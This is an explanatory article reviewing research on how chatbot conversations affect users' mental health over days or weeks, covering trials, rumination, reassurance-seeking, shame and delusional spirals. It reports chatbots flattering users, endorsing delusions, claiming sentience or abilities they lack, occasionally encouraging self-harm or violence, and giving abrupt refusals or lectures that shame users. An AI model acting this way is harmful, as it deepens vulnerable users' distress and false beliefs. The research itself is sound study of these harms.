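# Predicting delayed and diffuse psychological effects of conversational AI on users

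## What delayed and diffuse effects are, and what it means to predict them

People ask chatbots for comfort and advice about their lives, as well as for recipes and computer code. Researchers can easily find out how a user feels at the end of a conversation, but some effects on mood, belief and behaviour are delayed, appearing only days or weeks later. Some are diffuse, so slight in each person that they show only in the averages of large groups. Psychologists and AI researchers are trying to measure both kinds of effect and to find out whether people or models can predict them from the conversation itself.

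In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot at eleven at night that a close friend has not answered her for two days and must be angry with her. The chatbot replies warmly that anyone would feel hurt and that she deserves friends who write back, then asks if she would like to go through the last few messages to work out what went wrong. She feels better at once, taps the thumbs-up button, and goes through the messages until one in the morning. She returns with the same worry on each of the next two evenings and does not ring the friend. By the end of the week she is sleeping badly, feels surer that she did something unforgivable, and has turned down a party because the friend might be there.

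Nothing in the reply was false or cruel, and a stranger would probably have rated it highly too. The reply may have done no harm, since the week might have gone badly anyway.

### Delayed effects and diffuse effects

A delayed effect is a change in a person's state that appears hours to months after the conversation that contributed to it. The woman's bad week is an example if the reply contributed to it. A diffuse effect is too small or too scattered to see in one person or one reply, but can be measured across many.

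An effect can be delayed without being diffuse. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. By the end, relatives can usually see the change. They also stress that a person can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people without the chatbot producing one overtly unsafe sentence. An effect can also be diffuse without being delayed, for example if a change of wording slightly lowered the mood of ten million readers for ten minutes. The hardest effects to catch are both delayed and diffuse, such as a slight worsening of average mood after a month of use.

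Delayed effects can be good. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and wellbeing, mentions an experiment in which students talked with an AI agent about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who talked about social interactions reported more contact with people the next day.

### Ratings, trials and questionnaires

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to single replies. Raters compare candidate replies and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of RLHF, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score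 well with that model. A per-turn rating is a user's or hired rater's judgement of one reply, made just after reading it. The woman's thumbs-up was a per-turn rating, and she gave it a week too early for it to reflect what followed.

To learn about later effects, researchers have to go back to the same people. In a randomised trial, they first assign people to conditions at random. This spreads their other differences roughly evenly across the groups, so the researchers can attribute a later gap between the groups to the conditions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was and whether the conversations were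 about personal matters or politics.

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly without assigning them to different conditions. In *How much change is enough?*, for instance, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 primary-care patients four times at two-week intervals. Panel studies are good at showing who changes and when, but much weaker at showing why. If heavy chatbot users become lonelier over a year, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or people who were already growing lonely may have turned to it.

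Both kinds of study rely on short questionnaires, four of which recur in this literature. *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9, GAD-7* (Arrona-Gómez, Godino-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard scoring of the PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5.

| Scale | What people answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them, from never to often. The full form has 20 statements, and shorter forms exist | 20 to 80 on the full form; higher means lonelier |
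| PHQ-9 (depression) | How often nine symptoms troubled them over the past two weeks | 0 to 27; 10 or more suggests a probable case |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | How often seven symptoms troubled them over the past two weeks | 0 to 21; 10 or more suggests a probable case |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | How much of the time five positive statements held true | 0 to 100; higher is better, and below 50 suggests poor wellbeing |

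These are screening tools, so a score past the cut-off is not a diagnosis. The two-week window also matters when studying delay, because if the woman had filled in a PHQ-9 seven days after her conversation, half of the period it covers would have come before the reply.

### Three prediction tasks

"Predicting the effects of a chatbot" can mean three things, and evidence that someone can do one is only weak evidence that they can do the others.

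Predicting who will get worse is the easiest kind of prediction to set up. A forecaster uses what they know about a person today, perhaps a PHQ-9 score, age, hours of chatbot use and some transcripts, to estimate the person's PHQ-9 score next month. Panel data are enough, and any variable that improves the forecast can be used, whether or not it affects the outcome. Someone with a high score today will probably still have a fairly high one in a month, whichever chatbot they use, so a forecast can be accurate without containing any information about the chatbot's effect.

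Predicting the average effect of a chatbot design means answering a causal question, such as how the same population would fare with a warm chatbot compared with a reserved one. A randomised trial measures this directly, and a forecaster can try to predict the result before the trial runs. The result is one number for the whole group, so an average effect of zero could mean that the design changed nobody, or that half the users improved and the other half got worse by the same amount.

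Predicting what this reply does to this person is what a chatbot would need in order to choose between two replies for the sake of someone's next month. The quantity to predict is the causal effect of the reply:

E[Y(t+h) | history, reply a] − E[Y(t+h) | history, reply b]

The moment of the reply is *t*, eleven at night in the invented case. The horizon *h* is the time from the reply to the measurement, say three weeks. *Y* is the outcome, for example a PHQ-9 depression score, so Y(t+h) is the woman's score three weeks later. The history is everything the forecaster knows about her up to *t*, including the conversation so far. The vertical bar means "given". Reply *a* is the warm one she got, and reply *b* is an alternative, perhaps one that acknowledges the hurt and suggests ringing the friend in the morning. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the three weeks might go,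 since a cold or a row at work could also change her score. If the expected score is 9 after reply *a* and 8 after reply *b*, choosing *a* over *b* raises her expected depression score by one point.

The subtraction gives a causal effect only if a person or chance picked the reply independently of the user's condition, or if the history contains everything that influenced both the reply and the later score. Suppose a chatbot tends to comfort people who sound desperate and give practical replies to people who sound calm. The people it comforted will then be worse off on average a month later, even if the comfort helped them. Chatbots have one advantage over human advisers here, because they normally draw each reply partly at random from a range of likely ones, so two people who had typed exactly the same text could get different replies. But long conversations almost never match word for word,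 and the randomness often changes little beyond the phrasing.

The conversation history also leaves out much about the user. Morrin and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from a transcript, because two users may write much the same sentences while one is settled and the other is agitated and rigid. A forecaster who sees only the text will make the same prediction for both.

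Even with more data about the woman, nobody could observe both outcomes in the subtraction. She got reply *a*, so the three weeks that would have followed reply *b* never happened. Trying reply *b* the next month does not help much, because by then she has already lived through reply *a*. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually get around it by averaging over many people, some of whom got one reply and some the other. If the history is empty and *a* and *b* stand for two chatbot designs, the formula gives the average effect that a trial measures. Each fact added to the history makes the prediction more personal but leaves fewer comparable people to check it against.

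### How a tiny average effect adds up

A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores in a group, and researchers use it as a unit to compare effects across scales. Suppose that scores on a measure of distress follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that clinicians start to worry at a cut-off 1.5 SD above the average. About 6.7% of people score above it. If everyone's score rose by 0.06 SD, the cut-off would be only 1.44 SD above the new average, and about 7.5% of people would score above it. In a population of one million, that is about 8,000 more people.

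The figure of 0.06 comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People who had discussed personal matters for a month finished 0.06 SD worse on a combined measure of emotional health than people who had discussed politics (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). The bell curve and the cut-off are assumptions made for the arithmetic.

Hardly anyone could notice a change of 0.06 SD in themselves. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used data from trials in which patients with depression filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 and said whether they felt better, the same or worse than last time. Patients who felt "slightly better" had improved by about two points more than those who felt "about the same", which is 0.5 to 0.6 SD. Patients who felt slightly worse differed from those who felt the same by between one and two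 and a half points on the PHQ-9, depending on the follow-up. These patients' scores had an SD of 5.8 points when the trial began, so 0.06 SD is about a third of a point on a questionnaire scored in whole points.

The example assumed that everyone shifts by the same small amount, but the average alone is not enough to confirm that. The mean would also worsen by 0.06 SD if 94% of people did not change and 6% got worse by a full SD, which many of them would feel. The share beyond the cut-off would then rise to about 8.1%, an increase of 14,500 people per million instead of 8,000. A small average change is therefore weak reassurance about individuals, because it may consist of many imperceptible changes or a few serious ones.

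The average effect of one reply is also far smaller than the effect of a month of conversation. If each of the trial's twenty or so sessions held ten replies (a guess), an effect of 0.06 SD spread evenly over them would be 0.0003 SD per reply. By the usual standards of statistical power, and without adjusting for people's starting scores, a trial would need around 4,400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.06 SD, and about 174 million in each to detect 0.0003 SD. Real effects surely do not spread evenly, and a reply that decides whether someone calls a friend probably matters more than the two hundred around it. Still, nobody can simply measure the later effect of every reply when the samples needed are this large, which is why forecasting those effects is attractive.

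### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support in 2026 range from a tenth to about a third, mostly because researchers counted different groups and asked different questions. The most careful American estimate, which is also the lowest, comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. It found that 49% use chatbots at all, and one in ten uses them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30.

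Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* presents a May survey in which 27% of online American adults used AI for social and emotional purposes. This broad category includes entertainment, relationship advice and romantic conversation, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*. Half of the people in it, or about 13% of online adults, agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, which is close to Pew's figure.

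The share of people who turn to AI for emotional support is higher in surveys that count only AI users. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress it was almost half, so those who seek this help disproportionately include the people with the most to gain or lose from a reply. In Britain, *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives a figure of 31% among regular users of language models, from a survey in December 2025. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues answered a broader question about the past year, which also included companionship and social interaction. A third said they had used AI for these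 purposes, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND Corporation study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND estimates that this represents roughly 8.2 million young people, most of whom had told nobody about it.

With this many users, even very small percentages amount to many people. Pew's one in ten is about 27 million American adults, and a shift of 0.06 SD in all of them would move more than 200,000 additional people past the cut-off in the example above. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, its maker, OpenAI, published estimates of how many showed signs of distress or unhealthy attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.15% of users in a given week showed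 signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, or about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These estimates don't distinguish between a user who was already manic before opening the app and one whose mania grew over weeks of conversation.

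## How a reply can lead to rumination, shame or repeated reassurance-seeking

Psychologists were studying how supportive conversations can backfire long before people had them with chatbots. Their research, mostly on friends, relatives and therapists, suggests three ways a well-meant reply could leave someone worse off. It could keep them dwelling on a problem, relieve a worry in a way that leads them to ask again, or make them feel judged for asking.

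Suppose the woman whose friend has gone quiet writes: "She's ignoring me. I must have done something awful. Please tell me she doesn't hate me." A warm reply might be: "I promise she doesn't hate you. You deserve better than being ignored like this. Tell me everything you both said last week and we'll work out what went wrong." A cautious reply might be: "I can't help with personal conflicts. It isn't healthy to depend on someone else's approval. If you are struggling, please contact a mental health professional."

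| Wording | What it might feed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise she doesn't hate you" | Reassurance-seeking | It ends the doubt at once, with a certainty the chatbot cannot have. When the doubt returns, she has a reason to ask again |
| "You deserve better than being ignored like this" | Rumination | It treats her guess that the friend is ignoring her as a fact |
| "Tell me everything you both said last week" | Rumination | It invites her to go over the same events again |
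| "It isn't healthy to depend on someone else's approval" | Shame | It finds fault with her just after she has confided |
| "I can't help... please contact a mental health professional" | Shame | It closes the conversation and implies that her hurt is abnormal |

These predictions are based on theory, and the replies are invented. The earlier alternative, which suggested ringing the friend in the morning, would probably be less risky, especially if the chatbot admitted that neither it nor the user knows why the friend is silent.

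### Rumination

Ruminating means repeatedly going over a problem and the bad feelings around it without getting closer to a solution. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described a shared version among children and adolescents, which she called co-rumination. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* quotes the definition as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic (two-person) relationship". The friends rehash a problem, speculate about it, encourage each other to keep talking and dwell on how bad it feels. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends discussing a girl's fight with her boyfriend from every angle.

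Rose linked co-rumination to closer friendships and to more symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* describes later research that followed adolescents over time and found both links again. The closeness may help keep the habit going, since *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* cites longitudinal studies in which co-rumination and friendship quality each increased the other.

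Co-rumination starts when someone tells a friend about something hurtful, and the friend listens, agrees and asks for more. The person feels understood straight away, but their mood can worsen during the conversation, particularly if neither friend tries to move on to a distraction or a solution, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. If this becomes their usual way of talking, their problems start to seem larger and they see fewer solutions.

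The links between co-rumination and distress are modest, and researchers have had trouble establishing which causes which. In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, adolescents who co-ruminated one SD more than average had 0.17 to 0.19 SD more anxiety, depression and stress, after adjustment for their earlier distress. But the researchers measured co-rumination in the same survey as those outcomes, so unhappy teenagers may have co-ruminated more because they had more problems to talk about.

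Co-rumination doesn't harm everyone. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Van Zalk and Tillfors, 2017) followed 526 adolescents over three surveys. Social anxiety predicted later depressive symptoms, but among the more socially anxious adolescents, this link was weaker for those who co-ruminated with online friends. This complicates extending the theory to chatbots, because a chatbot is probably more like an online friend than a classmate. The effect of support also seems to depend on who receives it. In *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence*, support was associated with a relative increase in depressive symptoms over time in pairs of friends who already had more of them, and with a relative decrease in other pairs.

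Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, drew on this research to measure how a chatbot responds to distress. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models then scored 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

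- Soothing comforts the user, for example by calling their feelings understandable.
- Reframing offers another way to see the situation.
- Endorsing agrees with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame, or intensifies the emotion.

Soothing behaviours were nearly universal, each appearing in 80% to 93% of replies, while each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19% to 40%. The instruction to act as a friend or a therapist changed the mixture:

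| Change from the uninstructed chatbot | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a friend | +0.35 SD | −0.08 SD | +0.21 SD |
| As a therapist | +0.48 SD | +0.22 SD | −0.10 SD |

Replies to venting, in which people were already describing events in bleak terms, also contained more endorsing than replies to requests for advice, by 0.31 SD. When 94 members of the public rated a sample of the replies, they found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). By majority vote, they also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsing that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. This comparison is shaky, though, because the annotators agreed only moderately with each other about endorsing (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

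Chi and colleagues measured only one part of co-rumination, because they studied first replies and co-rumination takes a longer conversation. Their nine behaviours did not include encouraging the user to keep talking about the problem. Endorsing can also be right, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly. The main limitation is that the study did not follow any users.

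Evidence on the immediate effects of venting to a chatbot is limited. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which venting to a chatbot eased young adults' negative feelings but did not significantly reduce their stress or increase their sense of social support.

Researchers have mostly had to rely on users' memories to study later effects. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Those who recalled more help with organising their thoughts also recalled better outcomes after their conversations (correlation 0.35). Sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement or praise, had the strongest link with bad outcomes (0.39). Both results fit the idea that a conversation should help the user make progress,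 but people who felt worse may also have remembered the chatbot less favourably.

There is good evidence that chatbots often agree with a distressed person's interpretation of events. The claim that this makes people ruminate more weeks later is inferred from research on teenage friendships. The analogy is imperfect. Unlike a friend, a chatbot has no troubles of its own to add to the conversation, but it also won't change the subject out of boredom, as a friend might.

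### Reassurance-seeking

The clinical theory of reassurance is more precise and comes largely from work on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, intrusive thoughts, called obsessions, and perform compulsions to relieve the distress these thoughts cause. Asking another person for reassurance can be a compulsion, like the more familiar examples of washing and checking.

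A man who touches a door handle might fear that he has caught HIV. His anxiety rises until he asks his wife, and falls when she says he is fine. Because asking relieved his anxiety, he is more likely to ask next time, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. He also doesn't learn that he could have tolerated the doubt without an answer. Exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, gives patients the chance to learn this. They face what they fear without carrying out the compulsion, so they can compare what they expected with what happens. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains that reassurance may weaken this learning by ending the uncertainty too soon.

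When relatives keep answering a patient's requests for reassurance, the patient's symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. But relatives also get tired, hesitate or refuse, whereas a chatbot can give detailed answers at any hour, even after dozens of requests. Zaboski and colleagues suggest judging any source of reassurance by how fast it answers, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it addresses the particular fear, what it costs and how often the person can ask. They argue that a chatbot could be an unusually strong source of reassurance, but say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens corrective learning.

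Health anxiety, persistent worry about being or becoming seriously ill, is a closer precedent because people already go online about it. Researchers call repeated health searching that raises distress cyberchondria, and *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a pooled correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study that is more useful for prediction. People with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved, and an average effect could hide this difference. For chatbots, *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* says a causal link has not yet been established.

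Chatbots do supply reassurance. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same two scripted scenarios to 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots. The chatbots offered reassurance 1.6 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for the therapists. The therapists asked for more detail about twice as often as the chatbots. The chatbots dated from May 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

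Some people with OCD use chatbots to seek reassurance. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from an OCD forum on Reddit, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. One person joked that their friends probably thought they were better, when they were really just asking ChatGPT instead. Another insisted that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. One user reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, but another said it had encouraged compulsions. These posts show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is or whether it makes OCD worse.

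Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes "Hailey", a patient in her mid-twenties who began using ChatGPT for work emails. Over two years she came to ask it whether messages sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest and whether graduate schools would accept her. She felt more confident in the short term but trusted her own judgement less in the long term. Asking about admissions made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. When ChatGPT reassured her, she asked, "Are you just saying that?" The sequence matches the theory closely, but Armstrong used no standardised measures and cannot say how confident Hailey would have been without ChatGPT.

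In *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), the first author, who has panic disorder, analysed three years of his own conversations with ChatGPT. Of 792 ChatGPT replies about panic and related symptoms, he classed 114 as mainly reassurance and 97 as mainly attempts to interrupt his compulsive checking. In one conversation, he sent a blood-pressure reading and asked if it was dangerous. ChatGPT reassured him, so he measured again and reported back. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79, ChatGPT asked him to stop checking. He mentioned only then that he had taken more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The excerpt ends with ChatGPT proposing that he stop, so it does not show whether he did.

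His full panic attacks became much rarer over the three years, but he also received counselling and medication for much of that time, so ChatGPT could have helped, hindered or made no difference.

The blood-pressure conversation also shows why this effect is hard to predict from a single reply. The same answer may be useful when someone first asks about a reading but reinforce a compulsion after the thirtieth measurement. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would need to know how often the person has already checked, including in other chats and with other people.

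### Shame

People may tell a chatbot something they are ashamed of because they expect it not to judge them. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain with mental-health conditions, who gave this as one of their reasons for using language models. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 53% of participants turned to AI partly because they worried that a person would judge or misunderstand them, and 62% partly because they did not want to burden anyone. Most were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so a lack of care cannot fully explain why they turned to AI. Both studies report people's own explanations, and neither measured whether they disclosed more to AI than they would have to a person.

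If such a user then gets a lecture, an abrupt refusal or a scripted referral, the theory predicts that they will take it as a judgment of them as a person. The immediate hurt could make them less willing to tell someone else, such as a doctor.

Users have given good descriptions of how a chatbot's refusal can hurt. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 people from the two groups. One user felt shame when a chatbot told her she was "bringing up something inappropriate". Another remarked that alcohol tires him more as he gets older, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A user quoted by Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*,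 said that after a rejection "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for this, but naming the harm does not test whether refusals cause it.

There is little evidence that the hurt from a refusal lasts. Only 13 of the users surveyed by Tang and colleagues had themselves been refused while seeking support. Participants also read descriptions of refusals and rated their likely effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07, close to neutral, for the long term, which suggests they expected the harm to fade. Individual users' reactions differed. One was angry when ChatGPT urged him to seek help but later decided the advice was right. Another came to accept a refusal but still felt that nobody could help.

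The professionals mostly supported referring people in crisis to human care, even if doing so caused some hurt. One compared a chatbot's refusal to a therapist having to report a client's suicidal intent. The client may feel betrayed and decide to say nothing more, but the therapist can then work to repair the relationship. It is unclear whether a chatbot could do the same. This comparison is the study's main link to human relationships, and it is based on clinical experience.

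The best figures on whether referrals discourage people from seeking help come from Varadarajan and colleagues. About 89% of their participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and most of them approved of it. But people who had received this suggestion more often were not clearly more or less likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The interval is wide enough to include either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable deterrent effect.

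People were more likely to contact a trusted person when a chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). The suggestion may prompt people to reach out, or chatbots may make it more often to people who mention having someone to call.

A standard referral may also not address the reason a person chose a chatbot, whether or not it makes them feel judged. About a fifth of the participants were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that a hospital admission would leave her husband, who has Alzheimer's, with nobody to look after him, and a crisis number does not address that fear.

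*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts how many times, up to ten, a user can refuse outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it, but does not measure how this persistence affects users. Researchers could test the shame theory directly by randomly assigning people to different wordings of the same referral and asking them a few weeks later whether they had told anyone else about the problem.

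## How long conversations reinforce delusions

Unlike people who keep seeking reassurance, people with delusions stay sure of something false. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A delusion may be persecutory (my neighbours are poisoning me), grandiose (I have found the equation that explains everything) or erotomanic (a celebrity secretly loves me). Psychosis is a broader term and can also involve hallucinations, disorganised thinking and speech, and trouble coping with everyday life.

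"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Patients described as having it receive ordinary diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Morrin and colleagues attribute the term to the media, although some medical researchers now use it too. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, instead uses "AI-associated psychosis" for symptoms that begin or worsen during a period of chatbot use. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), also prefers this term because "AI psychosis" implies that AI caused the illness. A "delusional spiral" is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together.

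### The proposed feedback loop

In a *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot, but it does not claim that the chatbot believes anything.

Suppose a man suspects that his team left him out of lunch on purpose. Like most people, he gives more weight to evidence that fits what he already thinks (confirmation bias), so he tells a chatbot about the snub and leaves out a colleague's friendly email. The chatbot tends to agree with him, because preference training rewarded replies that raters liked, and raters like agreement. Each reply also depends on the conversation so far, so the more suspicious his messages become, the more suspicious the replies are likely to be. A memory feature can carry the suspicion into new chats.

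The man may take these replies as the independent opinion of a well-informed outsider, when they mostly reflect what he has typed. He becomes more convinced and writes with more certainty, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. He also finds the chatbot easier to talk to than his colleagues. As he withdraws from them, he loses contact with the people best placed to tell him that nobody planned the lunch.

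Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and in socially anxious people, who may prefer a companion that is unlikely to reject them. When they had one copy of a language model play a suspicious employee and another play the chatbot, paranoia in each one's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. Because no people took part, this is evidence only about how chatbots respond to suspicious text. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their proposal as speculative.

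### What the chat logs contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through an online survey, referrals from journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the chatbot's model was recorded, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

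One participant began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, another participant came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. A third became convinced that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

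After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fit. Most codes counted as present if they scored at least 7, and the most sensitive ones if they scored at least 9. Human raters then checked 20 messages for each code.

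| Behaviour | Share of that party's messages, averaged over participants | Matches that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot treats the user or their ideas as momentous | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims abilities it does not have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
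| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| User says they feel isolated | 1.6% | 9 of 10 |

Some of these shares are probably too high. In the check's randomly chosen messages, Gemini found 49 matches, while the majority of human raters found 25. The figure for sentience looks reliable, but the figure for momentous ideas does not.

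The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots were leading the users, because chatbot messages are often longer and have more room for such statements. The logs also provide little information about isolation, the last part of the proposed loop. Sixteen of the 19 participants mentioned at least five times that they felt isolated, but nobody measured how much time they spent with other people.

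After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and about four times as likely to imply that it was sentient. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After they expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in about a third of cases. The two figures for encouraging harm are unreliable, because human raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 instances they checked in each category.

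Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages preceded longer engagement. For each message, they counted how many more followed in the same conversation, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient or treated the user's ideas as momentous.

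The method cannot show that these messages kept people talking. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, while halfway through one of 100, only 50 do. Once the analysis adjusts for position, it mostly compares the total lengths of conversations. The result means that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations, which could happen because romance prolongs a conversation or because people who talk for hours are more likely to become romantic.

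The study also cannot show how common delusional spirals are, because every participant had reported harm and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. It had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may flatter those users just as often, in which case flattery would not help predict who becomes deluded. Moore and colleagues therefore warn against using their codes to classify conversations as delusional. They also had no diagnoses or other health outcomes to compare with the logs.

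### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from the same project to test whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. Their statistical model estimates how likely the next message is to endorse a delusion, given the delusional messages each party has already sent. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse. The chatbot's messages helped predict the user's next message even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, a relationship statisticians call Granger causality.

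A user's delusional message had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, with a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. Each party's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. When delusional messages come in quick succession, each arrives before the influence of the last has faded, so the effects add up. Over whole conversations, the strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

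Granger causality can be misleading if something the analysis leaves out drives both the user and the chatbot. If a man hints that the lights outside his window are signals, and the chatbot spells the idea out before he does, the chatbot's message will predict his next one even if he already believed the idea. An oncoming manic episode could have a similar effect by making his messages stranger every hour while the chatbot follows along. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes are possible. They also measured what people wrote from one turn to the next, and influence on that scale is only indirect evidence of what someone will believe in a month.

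### Clinical cases and how common they are

Case reports show the time course more clearly. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks of intense use, he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement, that he had found a way to predict the stock market, and that this would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs.

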